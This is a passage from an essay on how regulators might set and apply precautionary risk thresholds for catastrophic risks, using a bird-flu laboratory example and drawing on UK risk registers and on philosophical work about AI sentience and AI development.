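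People may also live with a risk they do not consider acceptable. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic from an unknown pathogen at 5 to 25 percent over five years. The government cannot remove this risk, but it has not judged it acceptable. A laboratory could therefore hardly argue that adding another percentage point would be consistent with current policy.

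Other writers start from the rights of the people exposed. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar discuss one such view, from the philosophers Petrenko and McArthur, who compare imposing a risk to playing Russian roulette. On their view, someone may play alone if she thinks the gamble is worthwhile, but she may not point the gun at another person without that person's consent, even if the chance of death is one in many millions and however much anyone would gain.

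Taken literally, this rule is absolute and would prohibit driving. Motor vehicles endanger thousands of people who have not consented, through crashes and pollution, and societies allow this because completely safe traffic would be extremely costly. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar argue that we cannot assume all the victims consent implicitly by using the roads, because they may include activists who oppose polluting vehicles and future generations who inherit the damage. Petrenko and McArthur themselves leave open how the size of a harm should guide policy when moral obligations conflict.

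Rights therefore do not determine a numerical threshold for risk, but they give the regulator a reason to set different thresholds for different people. Laboratory workers who understand the danger and volunteer for it can accept a higher risk of infection than should be imposed on people living near the laboratory, who were never asked. A pandemic would mostly kill people who had not consented to the risk, so its threshold should be relatively strict.

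Later generations cannot consent or vote. How much protection they get depends partly on discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits the further they are in the future. British officials discount when they appraise government projects. At an illustrative rate of 3.5 percent a year, a loss in 100 years counts for 1/1.035¹⁰⁰, or about a thirty-first, of the same loss today. A regulator who limited the discounted number of expected deaths would tolerate a probability about 31 times higher for a disaster a century away than for an identical disaster now. The former minister Oliver Letwin told the UK Parliament committee that discounting does not suit extreme risks.

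Letwin's criticism is persuasive for lives. Discounting makes sense for money, because people can invest it and have more later, but that doesn't justify counting a death in 2126 as a small fraction of a death today. But counting everyone who might ever live among the victims of an extinction would push the threshold so close to zero that no activity could meet it. A more workable standard is to give each later generation the protection that the present one demands for itself.

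Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar treat the threshold as a political choice. They think it is always morally wrong to impose a risk on people without their consent, even if the harm is as trivial as being squirted by a toy gun in a game of Russian roulette. But a political community has to reconcile the obligation not to impose such risks with its other goals, values and needs, and different communities can reasonably do so in different ways. A country suffering a famine may accept more risk from a new farming technology than a wealthy country would, because it needs the food.

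They recommend that each community agree on a standard form of argument for precaution, preferably through public debate. In difficult cases, citizens would discuss how bad the possible damage is, how far the value of the activity could compensate for it, and how plausible it is that the activity would cause the damage. The authors support debate because they expect it to help policymakers reach decisions that serve the community's ends. They do not claim that it makes a decision legitimate.

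This explains well why thresholds can differ between countries, but it works less well for a catastrophe that crosses borders, because a community's own goals can justify risks to its members more easily than risks to everyone else. If the country with the famine released a crop that could damage harvests worldwide, other countries would bear a risk they had no part in choosing.

If the threshold is a value judgement, as the political view holds, elected politicians should set it and answer for it, though officials are the right people to estimate how likely a disaster is. The official in charge of Britain's national risk assessment told the UK Parliament committee that the process was "pleasingly free of any sense of political interference". The committee wanted more involvement from ministers and more scrutiny from Parliament.

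Regulators and ministers both have imperfect incentives. Mark Walport, a former chief scientific adviser, told the committee that regulators get the blame when they fail to stop something harmful but not when they stop something beneficial, which would encourage them to set thresholds too strictly. Ministers have the opposite incentive, because they have little to gain by preparing for any given disaster, which will probably not happen during their term. If ministers set a threshold publicly and in advance, both groups have less room to follow these incentives in a particular case.

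### What the threshold limits

These arguments rule out some thresholds, but they do not single out a number such as 1 in 10,000. Whatever number a society chooses, it also has to decide what the number applies to. There are three main options, where *P* is the probability of catastrophe and *H* is the harm it would do:

- **A cap on probability.** Measures are necessary if *P* is greater than a set value, such as 1 in 10,000 a year.
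- **A cap on expected harm.** Measures are necessary if *P* × *H* is greater than a set value, such as 5,000 expected deaths a year.
- **A cap on the highest credible probability.** Measures are necessary if any credible estimate of *P* is greater than a set value.

The caps on probability and expected harm can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose one experiment has a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing 10 million people, and another has a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing a billion. With a probability cap of 1 in 10,000, the regulator restricts only the first experiment. But the expected deaths are 2,000 for the first and 20,000 for the second, so with a cap of 5,000 expected deaths, she restricts only the second.

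A probability cap is easier to use, because the regulator only has to decide whether an outcome counts as a catastrophe, but it treats all catastrophes alike. A cap on expected harm takes their size into account, but it requires an estimate of *H*, which may be as uncertain as *P*. It also has the same problem as Price's "low bar": as the possible harm grows, the permitted probability shrinks until nobody can tell it from zero. One compromise is to use a few probability caps, with stricter caps for larger classes of disaster.

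A cap on expected harm differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it leaves out the benefits. An experiment that exceeds the cap needs safety measures no matter how valuable its results would be.

The cap on the highest credible probability suits deep uncertainty because the regulator does not have to decide which expert is right or how much weight to give each. But, as with Hopster's focus on the upper end of the range, a single pessimistic estimate can decide the case. The rule is also open to abuse. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar mention cases in which companies have appealed to precaution to get rid of competitors who could not afford the procedures for proving their products harmless. Under this cap, a company would need only one alarming but respectable study to do the same.

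### When experts disagree

Much depends on the choice of cap. Suppose the threshold is a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a catastrophic escape, and one expert estimates the chance at 1 in 10 million while another estimates it at 1 in 1,000. The regulator could summarise their estimates in several ways.

| Summary | Result | Above the threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest estimate | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
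| Arithmetic mean | About 1 in 2,000 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 100,000 | No |

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by two: (0.001 + 0.0000001) / 2 = 0.00050005. The geometric mean is the square root of their product: √(0.001 × 0.0000001) = 0.00001. So with the same evidence and the same threshold, the regulator requires measures if she uses the highest estimate or the arithmetic mean, but requires none if she uses the geometric mean.

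The two averages differ because the arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimate, while a tenfold change in either expert's estimate changes the geometric mean by the same factor. If the optimistic expert lowered her estimate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10 billion, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall to about 1 in 3 million. If she said the risk was zero, the geometric mean would be zero too, regardless of her colleague's estimate.

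The right average depends on why the experts disagree. Sometimes they are all estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The geometric mean is then a sensible way to cancel out their errors. Sometimes they have rival theories of how a disaster could happen, and only one theory is right. If the regulator thinks each theory is equally likely to be the right one, her overall probability of a disaster is the arithmetic mean, and the geometric mean understates the risk. Disagreements about new technologies are probably more often of this second kind, since there are few measurements to get wrong.

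The arithmetic mean is still less cautious than the highest estimate. If ten experts said 1 in 10 million and one said 1 in 1,000, the arithmetic mean would be about 1 in 11,000, just below the threshold. A regulator using the highest estimate would require measures no matter how many optimists there were, as long as she found the pessimist credible.

A threshold of 1 in 10,000 is therefore incomplete until the regulator says which summary of the risk estimates she will compare with it. She should decide this before she sees the estimates, so that she can't choose whichever summary gives the result she wanted.

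### A cut-off in official use

A methodology document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) broadly confirms the cut-off used in the UK's National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document behind the government's public risk register. To include a risk, officials generally needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it would happen in the next year.

The methodology document also gives the figure as 0.00001 percent, which is a mistake, because a chance of 1 in 100,000 is 0.001 percent. An official who relied on the percentage would have included risks as unlikely as 1 in 10 million, a hundred times less likely than the rule intended.

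This cut-off determines which risks officials study. It does not mean that rarer risks are acceptable, or that an activity must stop if its risk is above the cut-off. In the language of a precautionary safety assessment, it is closer to a plausibility filter than a risk threshold.

It would make a poor threshold for catastrophes, partly because it does not get stricter as the harm increases. A 1 in 200,000 annual chance of killing 60 million people amounts to 300 expected deaths a year, but it falls below the cut-off. A 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people amounts to only 10 expected deaths, but it meets the cut-off.

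The result also depends on how officials describe the risk. They assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK Parliament committee called a subjective judgement between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. A pandemic that kills 20 million people is less likely than one that kills at least 200,000, so the risk could fall below the cut-off if officials chose the more severe scenario.

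When officials had too little evidence to assess a risk, they could leave it off the final list and place it under review, as they did with risks below the cut-off. Someone reading only that list cannot tell whether a missing risk is very unlikely or merely hard to estimate. Sam Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, told the Lords committee that the UK was probably poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate, and for unlikely risks with a high impact.

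Some of these rules have since changed. The UK government published the public version of the assessment, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July 2026. According to the accompanying guide, officials now consider the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two years only for malicious threats. The two-year horizon that *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* attributes to the assessment is therefore out of date for many risks. The older methodology document doesn't show whether the 1 in 100,000 cut-off still applies. The new register's lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2 percent, so a disaster with a 1 in 600 chance gets the same likelihood score as any rarer risk on the list.

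### Thresholds without numbers

Sometimes nobody can defend even an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A regulator who applied the cap on the highest credible probability would then have to restrict everything she did not understand, so she needs a test that does not require estimating that probability.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes requiring precautions for beings that might be sentient, such as some animals and AI systems, when the chance of sentience is "irresponsible to ignore", as *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* explains. Another test, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Per Sandin, is to do what a cautious person would do in the circumstances. Both tests make clear that the threshold is a value judgement. But two conscientious regulators could easily disagree about what is irresponsible or what a cautious person would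 do, and neither test gives them a way to settle the disagreement.

The UK's risk assessment contains a more practical alternative. According to the document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials could include an attack in the assessment without estimating its probability if they had credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out, and that the country was vulnerable to it. Investigators can examine each of these conditions separately.

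A regulator could write a similar list for the bird-flu laboratory. She might require measures if the strain can infect people, most people have no immunity to it, and it could realistically escape the building. Choosing the conditions still involves a value judgement, since a longer list means fewer restrictions. But once she publishes the list, the laboratory and its critics can argue about specific facts.

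She also needs a way to compare her options without probabilities. She could use maximin or minimax regret. Minimax regret selects the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given situation is the difference between its outcome and the best outcome that any option would have produced in that situation.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an example from Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water, which counts as a loss of 5, while the death of the lake counts as a loss of 12.

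| Option | Only the chemical can save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, the regulator does nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12 rather than −17. Under minimax regret, she adds the chemical. If she adds it and it turns out to be useless, she is 5 worse off than she could have been. If she does nothing and the chemical would have worked, she is 7 worse off.

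Hansson prefers maximin here because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people lose by being cautious. Neither rule uses probabilities, but the regulator has to make a value judgement to choose between them. Minimax regret also requires her to say how much worse one outcome is than another, whereas maximin only requires her to rank them.

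In some cases the choice of rule may make little difference. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* reports a pilot study in which researchers rated the capabilities a government would need in various AI crises, then ranked them under several decision rules. One rule favoured whatever helps in the most scenarios without backfiring, and another considered only the worst scenarios. Most of the rules produced nearly the same order, with coordination between institutions near the top. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so the ranking itself means little. But a regulator can run the same check on her own options, and if every reasonable rule favours the same one, she can act without waiting for agreement on which rule to use.

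### Objections to drawing a line

Critics of thresholds object that a sharp line treats nearly identical risks differently, such as 1 in 99,000 and 1 in 101,000. The difference between two such risks is much smaller than the error in either estimate.

The usual reply is to grade the threshold, so that the requirements increase in steps. The figures here are only an illustration:

| Annual chance of catastrophe | Requirement |
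| --- | --- |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | No licence until the risk is lower |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10,000 | A licence, with every reasonably practicable safety measure |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Ordinary safety rules |

A laboratory with an estimated risk just below 1 in 10,000 now has to do nearly as much to reduce it as one just above, so an error in the estimate matters less. The regulator could make the requirements rise even more gradually, for instance by requiring an additional safety barrier for each tenfold increase in risk. Cost affects what is reasonably practicable in the middle band, but no benefit can justify a licence in the top band.

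The top limit is still somewhat arbitrary, because the regulator could have set it at 1 in 9,000 or 1 in 11,000, although 1 in 10 would be much harder to defend. This is a good reason not to attach enormous consequences to a small difference in risk. It is not a reason to do without limits, since speed limits and the voting age are arbitrary in the same way and few people would abolish them for it.

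Grading helps little when the estimates run from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, since that range covers all three bands. The deep uncertainty that leads people to adopt a precautionary rule also prevents them from applying it. The philosopher Tom McClelland raises this problem in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*. Under the precautionary approach he examines, developers would have to protect an AI system if the probability that it is sentient exceeded a threshold. But researchers disagree about which features indicate consciousness, how to weigh them and whether they are evidence of it in a machine, so any estimate would have a large margin of error.

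McClelland does not expect better measurements to solve this. He attributes the difficulty to the "hard problem" of consciousness, which is to explain why any physical process is accompanied by experience.

A stricter rule has a similar problem. Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium on developing AI that might be conscious, and Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that developers should avoid making systems whose consciousness is uncertain. Developers could follow this rule without estimating a probability, but they would need to know which systems count as uncertain. Some people confidently deny that current language models are conscious, and others think the question is open. McClelland concludes that the two sides cannot even agree on how uncertain the matter is.

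His argument is weaker against a cap on the highest credible probability. A regulator with estimates of 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000 does not have to decide where the true risk lies. If she finds the higher estimate credible, it exceeds the cap and she requires measures. McClelland could reply that this only moves the uncertainty to the question of which estimates are credible. That is true, but for many risks, evidence can help answer that question. Accident records and inspections, for example, help show whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape is realistic. Machine consciousness has no comparable record, so the objection is much stronger there.

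McClelland's own solution is to ask whether an AI system has states that are good or bad for it, which he calls valenced states. He considers this easier to answer than whether the system is conscious. A being is sentient only if it is conscious and has valenced states, so if researchers could show that an AI system has no valenced states, they could conclude that it is not sentient without settling whether it is conscious. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. Biologists can conclude that they don't without knowing whether sharks are conscious, because sharks lack the cells they would need to tell colours apart. McClelland accepts that valence will be uncertain too, but he expects research to reduce that uncertainty.

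Regulators can use this approach for other risks by testing for something that a catastrophe would require. AI developers do something similar when they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The bird-flu strain is very unlikely to cause a pandemic unless it spreads easily between mammals, and a laboratory can test a weakened version for that. A negative result is good evidence that the risk is low, but a positive result does not show that the risk is high, since a strain that spreads easily might be mild or never escape. A regulator who relies on the test will therefore sometimes require unnecessary measures.

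The regulator also needs a default for cases where it remains unclear whether the risk exceeds the threshold. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* warns that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether someone has crossed it, can prevent governments from acting together, and gives climate negotiations as an example. If the rule doesn't cover these cases, the activity continues, which favours whoever benefits from the delay. The regulator could instead require inexpensive measures whenever credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and remove them if the applicant shows that the higher estimates are wrong.

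## Deciding which acts are assessed together

Suppose the bird-flu laboratory now plans a hundred experiments instead of one. Each has a 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic, and the regulator's threshold is 1 percent. If the laboratory applies for one licence at a time, every experiment passes easily. If it applies for all hundred together, the application fails, because the chance that at least one starts a pandemic is about 9.5 percent. The regulator therefore has to decide which acts to assess together before she can apply her threshold.

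Applicants will want her to assess their work in small pieces. A laboratory could even divide one experiment into daily sessions and apply for each day separately. The laboratory's opponents will want her to assess its experiments together with all other research on viruses, or with all of biotechnology. If she assessed all of biotechnology together, the total risk would exceed almost any threshold, and she would have to restrict everything.

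### How small risks add up

If each of *n* experiments has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.1 percent, this chance is 0.996 percent after ten experiments and 1.09 percent after eleven. The eleventh experiment therefore takes the series over a 1 percent threshold, although it is no more dangerous than the first.

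Thoma argued in *Time for Caution* (a 2020 talk, published as an article in 2022) that this situation is typical. Risks serious enough to call for precaution usually build up over time, so a precautionary principle is effective only if it constrains a series of decisions. She calls such a principle "diachronic". The usual formulations describe the harm, the evidence and the response, but to work this way they would also need to describe the set of acts they apply to.

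Thoma also claims that even a diachronic principle encourages delay, which precaution is meant to prevent. One reason is that thresholds are vague. Few societies could say whether they would tolerate a 0.5 percent chance of a pandemic but not a 2 percent chance. On the laboratory's figures, the total risk passes 0.5 percent at the sixth experiment and 2 percent at the twenty-first. Between those points, the regulator can correctly reason each time that one more experiment makes no real difference, and so never stop. A precise limit solves this even if the number is somewhat arbitrary.

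The other reason is that people ignore past risks. After ten experiments without a pandemic, the regulator may see no reason to count their risks against the eleventh, which still has only a 0.1 percent chance of starting one. But if she reasons this way every time, she will approve all hundred. Looking ahead helps only if she looks far enough. If she always considers just the next ten experiments, the total risk is always 0.996 percent, so she never has a reason to refuse.

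Whether a past risk is over depends on how quickly the harm would show. An escaped flu virus would probably make people ill within weeks, so a year without an outbreak is good evidence that nothing escaped. But the damage from chlorofluorocarbons went unnoticed for decades. When harm can stay hidden like this, the regulator should keep including past acts in the assessment, because the damage may already be under way.

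*Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle* analyses a decision-maker who does not know whether her past actions have passed a tipping point. The plan that looks best to her at the start no longer looks best later (time inconsistency), so she is tempted to abandon it. A precautionary limit imposed at the start can help her keep to the plan. The paper proves that such a limit is optimal when she is unlikely to pass the tipping point early on, because she would otherwise increase her activity too quickly.

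### The ruin argument

Taleb and colleagues take the more extreme position that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable, because small risks accumulate when they are repeated. They compare a global catastrophe to the ruin of a gambler who loses his whole fortune and can't return to the game. Someone who survives a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may think it reasonable to take the same chance again. But the probability of ruin is about 1 percent after a hundred exposures and 63 percent after 10,000, and it approaches certainty as the exposures continue.

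The mathematics is correct for a constant risk that people take forever. But most activities end, and the risk may fall as people gain experience. For independent risks, ruin is certain in the long run only if the individual risks add up to infinity, as they do when the risk is constant but not when it halves after every experiment.

The table shows the total risk for the laboratory under three assumptions. In the last column, the laboratory does not know whether its method is dangerous. There is a 10 percent chance that each use carries a 1 percent risk, and a 90 percent chance that the method is harmless. The first experiment therefore has a 0.1 percent risk, as it does in the other columns.

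| Experiments | Constant risk | Risk halves each time | Method may be harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.996% | 0.20% | 0.96% |
| 11 | 1.09% | 0.20% | 1.05% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.20% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.20% | 10% |

If the risk halves each time, the series never comes near the threshold. If the method may be harmless, the total can't exceed 10 percent, however many experiments are run. Safe experiments are also evidence that the method is harmless, so after a hundred of them the risk of the next one falls from 0.1 to about 0.04 percent, even if the laboratory has changed nothing. Risks from new technologies are often like this, because people doubt whether a disaster can happen at all. But ten safe experiments are only weak evidence, so the total still passes 1 percent at the eleventh, just as it does with a constant risk.

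The total risk can also grow faster than it would at a constant rate, because more people may start taking the risk. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation that any one of many actors could destroy by using a certain technology. In one example, the civilisation has an even chance of surviving 600 years if the number of actors stays constant, but only about 190 years if the number grows by 1 percent a year. A separate annual limit for each laboratory would therefore give less protection as new laboratories opened.

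The ruin argument also proves too much, because the risk of natural pandemics accumulates as well. If every repeated risk is treated as certain ruin, the regulator has no way to choose between continuing the experiments and stopping them. She has to compare how quickly the risk builds up under each option.

Taleb and colleagues would answer that some natural risks are practically zero, because life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That record is better evidence that life will survive than that any one species will, since most species that have ever lived are extinct.

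They also deny that all small harms accumulate. A coffee cup on a table survives millions of tiny earthquakes, although one large earthquake would break it. For the same reason, they would not apply the precautionary principle to small quantities of pollution, or to nuclear energy as long as the amount is small. But each new power station adds only a little to the total, so someone still has to decide which station makes the total too large to exempt.

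### The dispute over AI development

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, applies Thoma's argument to artificial intelligence in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Each decision to develop or deploy a slightly more advanced system adds very little to the chance of human extinction and may bring large benefits. A decision-maker who considers one system at a time will therefore probably go ahead, but the same principle would probably recommend caution if she considered all such decisions together.

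Vredenburgh points out that the narrow and wide scopes lead to different recommendations, so decision-makers can't avoid the dispute by looking for an option recommended under both. She expects culture and other outside factors to determine which scope politicians use, and politicians' short-term thinking about climate change makes her pessimistic.

Some harms also come from systems in combination, so an assessor who examines each system separately can miss the danger. Vredenburgh draws on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risks, in which AI gradually weakens connected institutions until a shock makes them collapse. She compares this to banks that reduced their cash reserves over decades of deregulation. While reserves were still high enough, a bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so there were no failures to prompt stricter rules. In such a system,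 adding up the separate risks would underestimate the total.

Vredenburgh was commenting on an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. In their reply, they accept her point "as a matter of politics", but argue that an ideal application of the precautionary principle would require a ban at some stage of AI development. First, they argue that this year's development makes later development more likely, because societies come to depend on AI and find it harder to turn back. A decision-maker should count that effect in the risk of this year's decision. Second, they expect the risk to rise gradually until it exceeds whatever level the principle allows, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

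An act's effect on later decisions could matter more than its direct risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a year of development has a direct risk of 0.1 percent. It also raises the chance that society becomes committed to a dangerous path by 10 percentage points, and that path has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The indirect risk is 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 percent, so the year exceeds a threshold of 1 percent. However, to count indirect risk, the regulator has to predict what other people will do. A developer can argue that its rivals would take society down the same path anyway, in which case its own decision adds almost no indirect risk.

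Their argument about gradually rising risk depends on whether they mean the risk from each year's development or the total over many years. If each year's development is more dangerous than the last, a regulator who assesses each year separately will eventually find one that exceeds the threshold. If every year carries the same small risk, only the total will exceed the threshold, so the argument assumes the wide scope that Vredenburgh says the principle does not require.

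Even if the danger does rise each year, the warning may come late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the period in which AI advances rapidly to its most powerful forms. Its baseline assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if no one tries to slow down, with three quarters of the danger falling in the last three months of full-speed development. If these assumptions are roughly right, a regulator who waited for a single alarming step would have very little time to act.

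### A budget for the whole programme

One remedy is a risk budget, a limit on the total risk of a programme. With a budget of 1 percent, the bird-flu laboratory could carry out ten of its planned experiments. To do all hundred, it would have to reduce the average risk of each to about 0.01 percent, a tenth of the current level. Splitting the work into smaller applications would not raise the limit.

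The arithmetic is easier if the regulator measures risk as "hazard", which she can add up. *Agreements Have a Clock* and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) both use hazard in their models of AI development. If the total hazard is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is *P* = 1 − e^(−*H*). Hazard and probability are almost equal for small risks but differ for large ones. For example, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe is a hazard of about 1.39, and halving that hazard reduces the probability to 50 percent.

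These models also separate step hazard, which comes from increasing the capability of AI systems, from state hazard, which comes from operating systems at a given capability for a period of time. In the models, step hazard depends on how far capability rises, so a company can't reduce it by dividing one large advance into ten small ones. State hazard continues during a pause, when step hazard stops, so a regulator who counted only new systems would miss it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that slower research adds state hazard, because developers spend more months at each level of capability.

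A pause can still save part of the budget if developers use it for safety research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, one year of this research multiplies the hazard at every later capability level by about 0.36. A regulator could therefore ask for the research before the riskiest steps. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so the practical benefit is uncertain.

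Deep uncertainty is a problem for any risk budget because there are no reliable numbers to add up. If credible estimates of the risk from one experiment range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, the total risk from a hundred ranges from about 1 in 100,000 to 9.5 percent. Using the highest credible estimate for every experiment is cautious, but it may use up the budget after a few experiments that were actually very safe.

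In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) raises a different objection to limiting the total risk from a series of acts. His example is a rule against punishing innocent people that tolerates a small risk of doing so. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the tolerated level, they would almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials. Applying the limit to the whole series would therefore rule out almost any criminal justice system for a large society.

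Huemer also asks whose acts should be assessed together. If a jury has to include the risks that other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises with every trial. If it includes only the risks it has taken itself, one jury might convict at 95 percent certainty while another needs 99 percent because it has already convicted someone who had a 4 percent chance of being innocent.

His example is a weaker objection to a budget for catastrophes, because it is not absurd to forbid a series of experiments that will almost certainly end in a pandemic. Society can survive some wrongful convictions and try to correct them. But the regulator still has to decide whose acts count towards the budget. If ten laboratories have used it up, she has to refuse an eleventh whose work is just as safe and perhaps more valuable. She could compare all the applications and choose those that offer the most benefit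 for their share of the risk, but only if they arrive at the same time.

Some people might prefer to limit the risk to each person instead of the risk of each act or series. Huemer shows that such a limit can forbid one act while permitting a far worse one. In his example, a soldier can end a war in several ways. He could shoot one person who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian, or he could let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If nobody may face more than a 10 percent risk, the soldier may not shoot, but he may destroy the city, because each resident of the ten cities had only a 10 percent chance of being killed.

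### Assessing policies and keeping count

The regulator could instead assess policies. She would ask whether it is safe enough to license every experiment of a given kind for the next twenty years, rather than whether one experiment is safe enough. This makes cumulative risk harder to ignore, since she has to estimate how many experiments the policy will allow. It also commits her in advance, which helps her resist allowing just one more.

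That estimate may be badly wrong. A policy that looks safe for a hundred experiments may not be safe for the thousand that follow if the method becomes cheap. A policy is also one decision in a series. A government could approve one policy for bird flu, another for coronaviruses and a third for smallpox, each with a risk just under the threshold.

*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* describes the same problem for farm chemicals. A regulator who uses a threshold might find each chemical acceptable but the whole set unacceptable, even if the chemicals do not interact. To be sure of avoiding this, she would have to assess together every chemical that anyone might ever submit for approval, which is not feasible. In a later paper, *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson adds that the regulator would have to foresee all her future decisions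 and remember all her past ones.

A standing body could keep a register of every licence, add up the estimated risks across laboratories, and revise the total as evidence arrived. It could also test how risks combine. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks came to rely on stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks similar work is needed to measure how vulnerable societies are to AI.

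Such a body would still have to decide when an old risk stops counting. If it never removes any, the total will eventually reach the limit and block all new work. If it clears the register every year, a 1 percent annual limit allows a risk of about 63 percent over a century. For harms that show quickly, it could set a separate limit of about 1 percent for the whole century, which averages about 0.01 percent a year. For harms that may stay hidden, it should also keep old activities on the register until there is good evidence that they did no lasting damage.

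It would also need authority over everyone who adds to the risk. Cappelen and colleagues note that a European ban on AI development would probably do little to reduce the total danger if the United States and China continued. A national body could record what foreign developers do but could not make them stay within its budget. If their work alone exceeded the limit, a strict budget would require the body to stop all domestic work, even work that made the foreign systems safer.

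## Choosing measures and deciding how long to investigate

If the regulator finds the bird-flu laboratory's proposal too risky, she still has to choose what to do about it. Refusing the licence is the most drastic option but not necessarily the safest, because a laboratory with worse equipment may do the work instead. She could also postpone the decision while scientists study the risk, but that research may take years and may itself be dangerous.

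### The range of measures and the burden of proof

The mildest measure is monitoring, where the work goes ahead but the laboratory tests its staff for infection and reports the results. In a staged trial, researchers start with a small or weakened version of the activity and need permission to move to each new stage. Design limits change the activity itself, for instance by requiring a second airlock. Toxicologists build a similar safety margin into chemical limits. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually take a dose found acceptable in animal experiments and divide it by 100 to set the acceptable dose for humans. A moratorium stops the work until a set date or until a condition is met, while a ban has no planned end.

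Before choosing among these, the regulator should ask whether there is a safer way to get the same result. Joel Tickner's six-step framework, "precautionary assessment", includes a separate step for comparing alternatives before selecting measures. For example, if researchers could design the vaccine from harmless fragments of the virus, the regulator might not need to decide how many airlocks to require.

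Some precautionary measures protect people and also produce evidence about the threat. The economist Alan Randall thinks remedies should do both, and that regulators need less evidence of danger before using a remedy they are likely to learn more from. For example, regular blood tests for laboratory staff who work with a virus catch infections early and, after a few years, show how often the virus gets past the safety equipment. A ban on the work would also protect people, but regulators would not learn how dangerous the work would have been.

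Other measures are useful even if the threat turns out to be imaginary. Chisholm and Clarke, the economists who favour minimax regret, recommend "dual purpose" policies of this kind, such as climate measures that also reduce local pollution. Better flu surveillance in the hospitals near the laboratory is another example, because it would also detect natural outbreaks.

The regulator also has to decide who must prove what. It could require the laboratory to show that its activity is safe, or the laboratory's opponents to show that it is dangerous, in either case to a set standard. The first rule would not require absolute proof of safety, which critics of the Wingspread statement say nobody can provide. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri discusses sharing the burden, so that people who want regulation provide some evidence of a serious threat and the proponent provides information about the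 activity.

The burden can also change with the measure. One reasonable division would be:

| Measure | Example | Who has to show what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Blood tests for staff | Critics show that an escape is a serious possibility |
| Staged trial | Weakened strain first | The laboratory shows that each stage met its safety targets |
| Design limits | Second airlock | The laboratory shows that the limits bring the risk below the threshold |
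| Moratorium | No work for two years | The regulator shows that milder measures are not enough, and the laboratory shows when it is safe to restart |
| Ban | Permanent refusal | The regulator shows that no available design is safe enough |

The laboratory bears most of the burden of proof in the middle of the table because it is best placed to collect the evidence. Arcuri points out that if the rule were "safe until proven otherwise", the laboratory might deliberately avoid studying its own risks. But a laboratory that has to prove its work safe also has a reason to design studies that find no danger. The regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the researchers herself and charging the laboratory for their work.

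### The objection that precaution paralyses

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong version of the principle cannot help with choices like these. Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all and, in Sunstein's words, leads "in no direction at all". For example, a government that closes its nuclear power stations for fear of an accident may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate.

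Sunstein argues that so many people find the precautionary principle useful because they look at only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice the harm a new technology might do more than the harm it might prevent. They tend to think that nature is benign. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, which is why plane crashes cause more public concern than heat waves. They also neglect probabilities and forget that a regulation aimed at one problem can cause another elsewhere. Sunstein recommends that regulators consider all the risks on every side of a decision, which he calls using "wide viewscreens", but he doesn't propose a replacement for the principle.

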